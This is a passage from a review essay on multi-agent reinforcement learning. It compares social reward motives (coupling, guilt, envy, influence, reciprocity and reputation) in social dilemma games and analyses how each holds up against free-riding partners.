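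The LASE agent protected itself by getting another agent to do the work, which was possible because the selfish learners' training counted gifts as reward. A partner outside the simulation would have to receive something it wanted. Kong and colleagues also leave open what would happen if agents could refuse gifts.

### Empathy or reciprocity?

Kong and colleagues describe LASE as a model of empathy, citing research which found that people's empathic responses depend on how fairly they think the other person has behaved. LASE models this dependence but not the response to the other's state, because its formula doesn't measure whether a co-player is hungry or doing badly. The Partner in Yoshida and Man's first two tasks can't act, so it could never do better than expected, and a LASE agent would give it nothing even if it were starving. A well-fed co-player could earn a large gift with one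 unexpected favour.

This is closer to reciprocity, and Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, use that name for a very similar calculation. Their agents, called Reciprocators, also compare their expected return after a partner's action with an average over what the partner might have done. They add up these differences over time and subtract the effects of their own actions on the partner. The result is a running balance of favours owed. A Reciprocator's intrinsic reward is

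balance so far · effect of its current action on the partner's expected return

If the balance is +2, an action that raises the partner's expected return by 0.5 earns a reward of 1. If the balance is −2, the same action earns −1, and harming the partner earns a positive reward. A LASE agent has no such balance and never gains directly from a co-player's loss. Unlike LASE agents, Reciprocators estimate how their actions affect the partner's own return, and Zhou and colleagues give them access to everyone's rewards for this purpose.

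Reciprocators also measure help against what the partner usually does, so a reliable helper eventually earns little credit with them. Zhou and colleagues update this baseline only periodically, using several past episodes, which makes it harder for a partner to manipulate.

Villin and Dimitrakakis infer from behaviour how much weight each agent puts on others' rewards. The weight can be negative, for agents that value harming others, but each agent applies the same weight to everyone else. This model would not fit LASE agents or Reciprocators, which treat co-players differently depending on what those co-players have done.

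Albarracin and colleagues keep an agent's concern for its partner separate from its estimate of the partner's friendliness. Their agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and continually update their beliefs about how much the partner cares about them. These beliefs help an agent predict what the partner will do, but the weight λ on the partner's payoff stays fixed. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator, an agent prefers to cooperate in a single round if

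λ > (1 + p) / 5

where p is the probability that the partner will cooperate. The threshold is 0.2 against a certain defector and 0.4 against a certain cooperator. An agent with a weight of 0.3 should therefore cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and defect against one it expects to cooperate, the opposite of reciprocity. The reason is that defecting against a defector gains the agent only 1 point and makes the partner lose 4, whereas defecting against a cooperator gains it 2 and makes the partner lose 3.

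When both agents had the same weight λ, they cooperated in about half of all rounds at λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% at 0.5. Learning about the partner raised cooperation slightly near the threshold. But λ is fixed, so an agent that correctly concludes that its partner doesn't care about it still cares about the partner just as much as before.

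## The motives compared on one decision and on shared test games

Nobody has tested all of these motives in a single experiment, but we can compare them by working out what an agent with each motive would do in the same situation. Suppose an agent holds a meal that restores 0.1 of energy, and can eat it or pass it to a partner. The agent is 0.1 below its set point, and the partner is 0.5 below its own.

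### Eat or pass

This calculation uses Yoshida and Man's squared drive and scaling constant of 100, and ignores the energy that each step uses. Eating the meal earns the agent a reward of 1. Passing it lowers the partner's drive from 0.25 to 0.16, which earns the partner a reward of 9. A coupled agent with w = 0.5 receives 4.5 from that change, more than it would get from eating, so it passes the meal.

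For motives that work on ordinary rewards, suppose the meal is one apple, worth 1 to whoever gets it. An agent with a weight of 0.5 on its partner's apples eats the meal, because 1 is more than 0.5. An agent with a weight of 0.85, the best value that Jaques and colleagues found for Cleanup and Harvest, also eats it. An agent with a weight above 1 passes the meal to its partner, but it would do so even if it were the one starving. No fixed weight therefore gets the meal to the hungrier agent in both cases.

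Guilt depends on who has eaten more. If two agents have the guilt weight of 0.05 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, and reward traces that keep 95% of their value at each step, the agent that stays ahead gains 0.16 by eating and 0.84 by passing, so it passes. The agent that is behind incurs no guilt penalty, so it eats. Since the hungrier agent has usually eaten less, guilt and coupling mostly lead to the same choice. They differ when hunger has some other cause. In Yoshida and Man's open field, an injury can bring an agent close to death even if it has eaten well. If its partner had eaten less, guilt would give the partner no reason to feed it, and envy would give the partner a reason not to.

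In the food-sharing and grid tasks, the partner cannot act, so the agent has no behaviour to influence. Its influence reward here is zero, and it eats for its extrinsic reward. In the open field the partner can act, but a meal may change its behaviour very little at a deficit of 0.5, because it can still move. If the partner's deficit were just over 0.7, the same meal would get it moving again, and the influence reward could be large.

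A LASE agent also eats, because a partner that can't act earns no gifts from it. A Reciprocator eats too, because such a partner has done it no favours.

In the method of trading places, Bussmann and colleagues' agent values its partner's situation by the future reward it would expect there itself. If that reward is a fall in drive, a hungry agent can expect more of it than a well-fed one, as long as food is on the way. The agent would therefore rate its partner's situation higher if the partner stayed hungry. A designer could avoid this by penalising the current drive on every step. A lone agent would behave the same way, but hunger would count as bad.

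| Motive | Choice | What the agent must observe | Whom it overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, w = 0.5 | Pass | The partner's energy or an outward sign of it | A partner whose need doesn't show |
| Weight of 0.5 on apples | Eat | Others' rewards | A partner much hungrier than itself |
| Guilt | Pass if ahead, eat if behind | Others' recent rewards | A hungry partner that has eaten more |
| Envy | Eat | Others' recent rewards | Any hungry partner |
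| Influence reward | Eat | Others' actions | A partner that can't act or wouldn't act differently |
| LASE | Eat | Others' actions | A partner that can't help, or helps only as expected |

Most of these agents need the information in the third column only during training, because the reward depends on it but the policy doesn't. But a coupled agent also needs it after training to time its help well.

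### The early scores

Jaques and colleagues published an early table of scores for several motives in both games. It gives the group's total reward at the end of training:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

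All three influence rewards beat selfish learning in both games. The inequity aversion scores come from Hughes and colleagues and are probably for guilty agents in Cleanup and envious agents in Harvest.

The scores are only roughly comparable for other reasons too. Jaques and colleagues copied the scores for inequity aversion without rerunning those agents, used the best settings for each of their own methods, and left out some Harvest runs. Fines also lower the totals of envious groups.

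Scores are even harder to compare across papers, because even the selfish baseline varies. Selfish groups scored 89 in Cleanup here, 248 in Mohamed and colleagues' version and zero in Guo and colleagues'. In Harvest, they scored 485, 211 and 67, respectively. A score from one paper means little without the selfish score from the same paper.

### The strongest recent results

Mohamed and colleagues ran the most careful recent comparison. They chose the settings for each method in separate trial runs and then trained eight new groups with them. Cleanup had five agents and Harvest had seven. "Poorest" is the return of the agent that earned least:

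| Motive | Cleanup total | Cleanup poorest | Harvest total | Harvest poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, predicted rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0.3 |
| Weight on others' true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 0.6 |
| Fixed ratio of own to others' true rewards | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
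| Predicted rewards used only to credit actions | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |

The two methods that place a positive value on others' true rewards have the highest totals in Harvest and high totals in Cleanup, but in both games they leave at least one agent with almost nothing. In Harvest, groups with a weight on others' rewards collected 657 apples, and one agent ended up with about 560 of them.

The highest total in these experiments was 2,196 apples, collected by Cleanup agents that had a weight on others' true rewards, saw only the area around them and had a memory of earlier steps. Again, the poorest got none. These agents trained for longer than the ones in the table. Under the same conditions, groups that used predicted rewards to credit actions collected 1,725 apples and had the highest Nash welfare. Willis and colleagues' total of 4,613 in Cleanup is higher, but it comes from seven agents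 in a different version of the game, so it doesn't show that sharing rewards is a better motive.

The benefits of social motives can disappear when a game is crowded. With nine agents in Harvest, five of six social learners ended with total rewards between −1,720 and −12,818. Totals this low are possible only when agents use the fining beam heavily.

Some high scores come from systems whose agents have no social motive. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' policies as computer code and revise them after seeing how the group did. In Gathering, the best code scored 4.59 for efficiency, compared with 0.77 for a conventional learner. In Cleanup, one model's code was 54% more efficient when the feedback included social measures such as equality as well as reward. That code assigned more agents to cleaning as pollution rose. These results belong in a separate category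 because, as *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), which automates the search for such code, explains, a single program controls every agent and is optimised for the group as a whole. The scores indicate how well a group can do in these games, but not whether agents with separate interests would do as well.

Language models that each control one agent have separate interests. In *OpenSocialJax*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest return in both games and one of the most even distributions of return. Stronger models delayed the group's failure but did not prevent it.

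### Where the results agree

Selfish learners do badly in nearly every version of both games. The main exception is the early version of Harvest in which a beam removes agents from play. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes the sustainable harvests in that version to the exclusion of rivals rather than restraint.

Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt and envy penalties and found that social signals help most when they arrive promptly. The last method in the table above also seems to work because its signal is prompt. When an agent strips a patch, its estimate of the other agents' prospects falls, so it gives less credit to the action that did the damage. In Harvest, groups trained this way ate their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for selfish groups.

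Some of the gain may not be social, though. Mohamed and colleagues also trained Harvest agents whose extra reward depended only on their own recent rewards. These groups collected 302 apples, clearly more than the 211 collected by ordinary selfish groups, and their poorest agent did better than the poorest agent under any social motive. Without such a control, researchers can't tell how much of a benefit comes from caring about others and how much from a change in the scale of the reward.

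No motive succeeds in both kinds of dilemma at producing a high total return that also reaches the poorest agent. Inequity aversion with predicted rewards comes closest in Cleanup but fails in Harvest. The most likely exception is the rule in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which combines a weight on the other agent's reward with a preference for equality. It produced higher and more equal returns than both selfish learning and inequity aversion in the two games. But those experiments had only two agents, so they provide little evidence about larger groups, where most of the other methods have problems.

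High group returns often hide inequality. The Harvest monopolist is one example, and Kong and colleagues found another in Cleanup, where two of four agents trained on the group's total reward earned nothing. Agents can achieve similar returns with less inequality. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) adjusts how agents learn when their individual and collective objectives conflict. In Cleanup with four agents, its method roughly matched the average return of agents trained on the collective reward and left the poorest agent better off.

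There is also some agreement that a sustainable group divides up the space it harvests. McKee and colleagues observed that agents can preserve the apples by harvesting in separate patches, and the best language-model code for Gathering also divided the map into territories.

### Where they conflict

The results for inequity aversion are the hardest to reconcile. In Harvest, it scored 750 in the early table and −1,935 in the recent one, likely because the number of agents with the motive differed. Hughes and colleagues got good results with one envious agent among four selfish ones, while Mohamed and colleagues gave the motive to all seven agents, any of which could start a fight. In Cleanup, inequity aversion raised returns in both studies, but *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* found that inequity-averse agents, like selfish ones, failed to learn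 effectively. Training groups of seven with one envious agent, then two, and so on would show whether the number of such agents explains the Harvest results.

In Jaques and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, agents with the best influence reward earned more than four times the return of selfish agents, but Kong and colleagues found that influence hardly helped. The difference might come from Kong and colleagues' version of Cleanup, where agents have to walk onto the waste to remove it and the map is only 8 by 8 squares. In the original experiments, an influencer was useful because it could see apples that others couldn't, and a small map may leave less to signal. Kong and colleagues also cite a later open-source implementation for this baseline, so the code or its settings could explain the difference.

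Results are mixed on whether agents do better with others' true rewards than with predicted ones. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with predictions and a look-ahead than with the true rewards, but in Harvest, agents with the true rewards had the highest totals. Mohamed and colleagues' predictions were weakest in Harvest, where the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned, so a better model might narrow the gap.

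### What coupled agents might do in these games

No published experiment appears to have tested homeostatic coupling in Cleanup, Harvest or a similar game. Yoshida and Man mention sequential social dilemmas only as a direction for future work, and Mohamed and colleagues cite coupling without testing it.

The closest experiment is probably *The Energy Society* (2026), in which five language-model agents of different sizes spend energy to act and shut down when they run out. In a competitive setting, they never donated energy. The three smaller agents stayed active for all 30 rounds, while the two largest lasted about 14 and 5 rounds. In a cooperative setting, agents donated energy to revive others, and one small agent used 29% of its actions to do so. The large agents lasted longer, but two of the small ones now shut down in some runs, and no agent earned more energy than it spent. Giving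 to whoever is in need can drain a group's energy if the neediest members also use it fastest. A coupled agent would have the same weakness, because its drive measures how hungry a partner is, not how soon the partner will be hungry again.

The following is reasoning, not a result. Suppose that each apple in Harvest restores 0.1 of energy and each step uses 0.003, as in the grid task. An agent then needs 30 apples over 1,000 steps. Seven agents need 210, almost the same number that Mohamed and colleagues' selfish groups collected. Those groups ate most of their apples near the start, but a homeostatic agent has no reason to do so, since eating at its set point brings a negative reward. Five agents would need only 0.15 apples per step. At Hughes and colleagues' regrowth rates, three empty spots with at least three apples nearby supply that much. Selfish homeostatic agents might therefore stop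 eating when full and harvest sustainably without any coupling.

A designer would have to make food scarce to bring the dilemma back. If each step used ten times as much energy, five agents would need 1,500 apples, more than any group in the early table collected. Coupling would then give an agent a reason to leave an apple for a hungrier neighbour nearby. It would give much less reason to spare the last apple of a patch, because the neighbours get hungrier only later, when they can't find food. Envy and guilt, by contrast, respond as soon as one agent gets ahead of the others. So in Harvest, coupling would probably improve the division of apples more than the total collected.

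In Cleanup, coupling could lead agents to take turns cleaning. Suppose all five agents are 0.5 below their set points. An apple is then worth 9 to a coupled agent that eats it and 4.5 if another agent does, so cleaning is worthwhile if it brings the others more than two apples for each one the cleaner gives up. Once the others' deficits have fallen to 0.1, each of their apples is worth only 0.5 to the cleaner, while one of its own is still worth 9. Cleaning would now have to bring them more than 18 apples for each one given up, so the cleaner does better to leave the river and eat. If the cleaner instead put a weight of 0.5 on the others' apple counts, the threshold would stay at two however hungry it got, so its hunger would give it no reason to stop cleaning.

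This prediction depends on how the designer combines the partners' drives. If the coupled drive included their average instead of their sum, each of four partners would have a weight of only 0.125. In an equally hungry group, cleaning would then have to bring the others eight apples for each one the agent gave up, and the agent might never start cleaning. Learning could be slow with either the sum or the average. The partners get hungrier on every step, which lowers the agent's reward whatever it does. The reward for cleaning also arrives only after apples have grown and others have eaten them.

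An experiment could separate the effect of coupling from the effect of getting full by comparing three kinds of group at several rates of energy use: selfish homeostatic agents, coupled homeostatic agents, and agents rewarded for apples, with a weight of 0.5 on other agents' apples. If the selfish homeostatic agents took turns at the river as readily as the coupled ones, getting full would explain the turn-taking, rather than coupling.

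## Which motives hold up against free riders

A partner exploits an agent if it gains by taking the agent's help and giving none in return. Any motive that makes an agent helpful could leave it open to exploitation, but most experiments so far don't test for this, because either the agents all share one motive or the partner can't act. The definition also covers partners that are too weak to help, so a good defence has to distinguish them from partners that could help but don't.

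### One Prisoner's Dilemma for every motive

The Prisoner's Dilemma that Kong and colleagues used is convenient for comparing motives because cooperating has the same effect whatever the partner does. The cooperator loses 0.2 and its partner gains 1.2. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −0.2 and the defector gets 1.2.

An agent that adds w times its partner's reward to its own prefers to cooperate if 1.2w is greater than 0.2, which means w must be above 1/6 (an α of 1/7 in Peysakhovich and Lerer's formula). This condition doesn't depend on the partner's move, so an agent with a weight above 1/6 cooperates even with a defector. A selfish partner that discovers this will defect, because exploiting the agent earns it 1.2 instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating. The agent still prefers being exploited to mutual defection. At w = 0.5, for example,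 its utility when exploited is −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.4, compared with 0 if both defect.

Peysakhovich and Lerer recommended prosocial agents for the Stag Hunt, but warned that in other games, making one agent prosocial may create new equilibria that are worse for that agent, and that in a social dilemma its partner may exploit it. In the new equilibrium of the game above, one agent always cooperates and the other always defects. Experiments by Madhushani and colleagues support this warning. Their selfish newcomer always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken it learned to exploit cooperators by defecting against them while giving way to defectors.

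A guilty agent loses utility only when it is ahead. Defecting against a cooperator puts it ahead by 1.4, so defecting is worth 1.2 − 1.4β. If β is above 1/7, this is less than the 1 it gets for cooperating, so it cooperates. Against a defector it is never ahead, so it defects and gets 0 instead of the −0.2 it would get for cooperating.

It has to predict its partner's move to do this. If it knows only the probability p that the partner will cooperate, and feels no envy, it cooperates when p is above 1/(7β), which is about 29% at β = 0.5. A partner that cooperated at random in 30% of rounds would keep the guilty agent cooperating, and would earn an average of 1.14 per round while the agent earned 0.16. An agent that compares running totals, like those of Hughes and colleagues, has some protection because it soon falls behind and then feels no guilt about defecting until it has caught up.

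The next table shows what each motive leads to when the agent knows that its partner always makes the same move. The coupled agent's payoffs are reductions in drive.

| Motive | Facing a cooperator | Facing a defector | Own total after 100 rounds with a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defects | Defects | 0 |
| Weight or coupling of 0.5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | −20 |
| Guilt, β = 0.5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
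| Envy | Defects | Defects | 0 |
| Influence reward | Defects | Defects | 0 |

The influence reward has no effect here because a partner that never changes its behaviour offers no influence to earn.

### Why guilt can still fail in a group

Hughes and colleagues nonetheless call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt failed in Cleanup unless most of the group had it. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilty agent in Cleanup can't refuse one partner at a time. Clean water makes apples grow for everybody, so an agent that stops cleaning because of a free rider also leaves the other cleaners with fewer apples. Each agent also compares itself with every other agent separately, so having less than a free rider doesn't reduce its guilt towards those who have less than it does. Suppose an agent has a reward trace of 4, two cleaners have 0, a fourth agent has 4 and a free rider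 has 20. The agent's guilt penalty is β/4 × 8, or 2β, the same as if the free rider had only 4. Guilt towards the two cleaners can make the agent clean the river even if the free rider eats most of the resulting apples.

Hughes and colleagues infer exploitation from the failure of mixed groups, but such a group could also fail because too few agents clean for any apples to grow. They could separate the two explanations by adding one selfish learner to four trained guilty agents. If the guilty agents kept cleaning and the selfish learner earned more than they did, it would be exploiting them.

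### Feeding a partner that has stopped foraging

A coupled agent responds to its partner's need, whatever the cause. If a healthy partner in the open field stopped collecting food, its energy would fall, and the coupled agent would earn reward by feeding it. Yoshida and Man didn't test this, since their partners are either helpless or equally coupled. Sanyal lists passive partners among the limitations of the corridor and food-sharing tasks.

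The Prisoner's Dilemma understates how well homeostatic coupling holds up against free riders, because its payoffs stay the same in every round. When drive grows with the square of an agent's deficit, the agent loses more reward by giving away a meal the hungrier it is, which limits how hungry a free rider can make it.

The limit can be worked out from Yoshida and Man's numbers, but it is a calculation and not an experimental result. It assumes a squared drive, meals worth 0.1 and a free rider that never forages. It also assumes that the agent feeding it, the host, knows its true energy, regularly finds food and decides about one meal at a time. By the giving rule derived earlier, the host is indifferent between eating and passing when

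free rider's deficit − 0.05 = (host's deficit − 0.05) / w

The host feeds the free rider when the free rider's deficit is above a threshold that depends on w and the host's own deficit, and eats otherwise. The free rider's deficit therefore moves towards this threshold and stays near it. At w = 0.5, the free rider settles near twice the host's deficit. For example, when the host is 0.3 below its set point, the free rider is about 0.55 below. At w = 0.25 the ratio is about four, and at w = 1 the two are equally hungry. When w is above 1, the host ends up hungrier than the free rider.

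The limit is on hunger, not on the number of meals given away. In the grid task, each agent needs about 30 meals per 1,000 steps. If the host can find 60, it gives half away for as long as the free rider lives, and both stay close to their set points. If it can find only 45, which is still more than enough for itself, it eats about 25 and gives away about 20. After 1,000 steps, the free rider is about to fail and the host is 0.5 below its set point.

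A free rider with a drive of its own is always hungrier than its host when food is short, so it would do better to forage if it could. Free riding is most attractive when the host has plenty of food or when the free rider would find it hard to collect its own.

The limit comes from the curve of the drive. If the drive were proportional to the deficit, a host with a weight above 1 would give away every meal until the free rider was nearly full, even if the host was starving. A partner that could fake a larger deficit would also get around the limit, because the host would respond to the hunger its partner displayed.

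### Making help conditional

An agent can protect itself by making its help depend on what its partner does. An agent playing tit-for-tat, a classic rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In the game above, it would lose 0.2 to a permanent defector in the first round and nothing after that.

In a long game there is no single move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapt tit-for-tat to such games as follows:

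1. Before meeting any partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against itself. For the cooperative policy, each side receives the sum of both rewards. For the selfish one, each receives only its own.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy.
3. Whenever the partner does something that the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates how the game would continue after each of the two actions. The difference in the partner's reward is what the partner gained by deviating, and the agent adds it to the partner's debt.
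4. When the debt passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. It then clears the debt and cooperates again.

The agent thus cooperates because its policy puts an ordinary weight on the partner's reward, and it can protect itself from free riders by switching to a policy without that weight. A designer could do the same with coupling by training one policy at w = 0.5 and another at w = 0.

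Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, the game described earlier in which each agent has an incentive to take the other's coins. The third column below compares the strategy's return against a defector with the return a second defector would have got in its place.

| Strategy | Return with a copy of itself | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating rather than defecting |
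|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Conditional | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Only the conditional strategy made cooperation the better choice for the partner, even when the partner was still learning. A new selfish learner learned to exploit a pure cooperator, but one paired with the conditional strategy learned to cooperate, and both agents then earned more. A stricter strategy, which defected forever after the first deviation, did no better than always defecting, because two trained policies never match exactly and it treated every harmless difference as a defection.

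The method takes a lot of computation because the agent has to simulate the game many times while playing it. The agent also needs to know how its partner earns reward, and it is exposed to a new loss each time it resumes cooperating with a partner that always defects.

*Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses a signal that is much easier to obtain, the agent's own past reward. The agent cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold set between what it would expect to earn with a cooperator and with a defector. In Fishery, one of the paper's games, two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1 point, but if an agent leaves it alone, it swims across, matures, and is worth 3 to the other agent. Agents that judged their partner only by their own catch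 kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that defecting against such an agent isn't worthwhile in the long run, provided that long-run rewards don't depend on how the game starts. This can take a very long time to hold if rewards depend on luck. In a version of Pong where scoring earns 1 point and makes the opponent lose 2, their agents lost 4.6 points to defectors, compared with 18.4 for pure cooperators. The researchers then gave the opponent a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points instead, which kept the average loss the same. Their agents' loss rose to 12.2, and their partners now did better by defecting. Agents using the method that simulates the consequences of each action lost only 3.1.

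### When the partner can't give

An agent that judges partners by its own reward can't tell one that refuses to help from one that is unable to. In Yoshida and Man's open field, for example, it might stop feeding an injured partner when that partner needed rescuing, because an immobile partner supplies no food. LASE has a similar weakness, since it gives nothing to a partner that can't act.

The simulation method should handle this case better, because an immobile partner couldn't have done anything more helpful, so its debt doesn't grow. But the simulation has to include the injury. An agent that didn't know about a partner's weakness would still overestimate what the partner could have done and might refuse to help it.

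Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the same problem with an experiment on people. One person chooses which of two dice will decide how money is split with another person. The fair die usually gives an equal split, and the unfair one usually doesn't. Somebody who judges only by results will blame a person who chose the fair die and was unlucky. The participants also relied heavily on results, so the mistake isn't limited to simple agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to consider both results and intentions.

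Coupling has the opposite weakness, because it helps idle partners as well as injured ones. One compromise would be to feed any partner that is close to failing and make any further help conditional. A free rider could still survive, but only by staying very hungry.

### Fines

Sanctions reduce the reward for free riding without withdrawing help. Envious agents in Harvest sanction free riders with the fining beam. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a fine of slightly more than 0.2 would make defecting against a cooperator worse than cooperating. At the beam's ratio of 1 to 50, the punisher would give up only about 0.004. But the actual beam always takes the full 50 points, which is why policing wastes so much reward.

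Agents that care about others are reluctant to fine free riders. If an agent gives the other's reward a weight of 0.5, each fine it imposes lowers its own utility by 26, 1 for firing and 25 for the other's loss of 50. A selfish agent loses only 1 point, but it would rather let another agent impose the fine, since all the others benefit if a free rider reforms. Fining therefore tends to require a motive such as envy, which can also start fights. Fining a partner that is too weak to contribute doesn't help, since it leaves the partner worse off and no more able to contribute.

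### Reputation among strangers

Tit-for-tat works only if the same agents meet again. In a large population they may not, but an agent can still act on what others have observed about its partner.

Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 500 learners that met at random for single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's, which were either good or bad. After each round, a central rule called a social norm gave the agent a new reputation, based on what it had done and on its partner's reputation. These are the new reputations under four norms:

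| Norm | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | Cooperation |
| Image Score | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Defection |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | Bad | Good | Defection |

The two successful norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, let an agent refuse to cooperate with a free rider and keep its good reputation. Cooperation probably collapsed under the other two because an agent that refuses a free rider gets a bad reputation. Even the successful norms work only if enough agents learn to treat good and bad partners differently before defection takes over, and Stern Judging needs fewer such agents than Simple Standing.

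Under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing, an injured agent that fails to help a good partner gets a bad reputation. Stern Judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who then helps the injured agent, while Simple Standing lets the helper keep its good one. A coupled agent could therefore rescue the injured one under Simple Standing without losing the trust of others, which makes that norm the better match for motives based on need.

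Reputation also deters free riders only if agents can see it. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), an agent sees its partner's reputation only with probability q, and otherwise treats the partner as good. Suppose that in the game above everyone except one defector helps those they believe to be good. The defector gets 1.2 from each partner that doesn't see its reputation, an average of 1.2(1 − q) per partner. Cooperators get 1 from each other, so defecting does worse than cooperating once q is above 1/6. This threshold is low, but the calculation assumes that every reputation is accurate.

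Keeping accurate records takes work. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that cooperation among strangers requires either a central assessor or agents that monitor one another. Chiva Gil's experiments assume a central assessor that sees everything. The next step in that project is to let agents pass on gossip, which may be wrong or dishonest.

Other recent methods build reputation into learning. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learn to rate their neighbours, and the ratings adjust the rewards those neighbours learn from. Defecting earned more reward at first, but cooperating gradually overtook it as the ratings improved. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), reputation promotes cooperation by changing how agents use social information when they learn, without rewarding them for cooperating. Both methods require every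 agent to learn in the prescribed way. A free rider built by another designer could ignore its ratings unless other agents also refused to help it.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together adapt to one another, so a high score may mean only that none of them has ever met a free rider. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that can detect this. Researchers train their agents in a game, stop them from learning, and then place them in the same game with agents they have never met. The test scores only the researchers' own agents. When these are the majority, it measures whether they still cooperate after a few strangers join. When they are the minority, it measures whether they can fit in with a group's habits. In a third kind of test, copies of a single agent fill every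 place. A group that relies on one agent to do all the cleaning is likely to fail this, because copies of the cleaner never eat, while copies of any other agent never clean and soon run out of food.

The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 tests in 21 games. Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on each agent's own reward and, except in purely competitive games, also on the group's shared reward. The agents trained on shared reward did worse overall. In two of the games, one of them a version of the Stag Hunt, they scored about as well as selfish agents during training, but when they played with strangers their scores were closer to those of random behaviour. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

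In Cleanup, however, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random. Refusing to be exploited doesn't help much if nobody cleans the river. The strangers also earned more on average when they played with agents trained on shared reward, as expected if those agents were generous to everyone. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will have to balance selfishness and prosociality according to the situation.

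The results don't show how much of the weakness comes from the motive itself. The credit problem with shared reward lowers scores even without defectors, and an agent that has never met a defector has had no chance to learn how to deal with one. Training agents on shared reward in groups that include some defectors would show whether experience is enough to protect them. The Prisoner's Dilemma calculation suggests that experience wouldn't be enough if the agents kept counting the defectors' rewards as their own, because cooperating would still be their best choice.

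A high average score in these tests doesn't prove that an agent has a robust social motive either. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed entries to a contest based on Melting Pot and estimated which abilities each one had. The top entries were more likely to score high in tests that didn't require prosocial abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. To show whether a motive holds up against free riders, researchers therefore need to report the results of tests with defectors separately.

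A suitable test of coupling would pair a trained coupled agent with a selfish learner in Yoshida and Man's open field, where both can forage. If the calculation above is right, the selfish learner should keep foraging when food is scarce, because relying on the coupled agent would leave it hungrier. When food is plentiful, it should have little reason to forage, and the coupled agent might collect nearly all the food for both.
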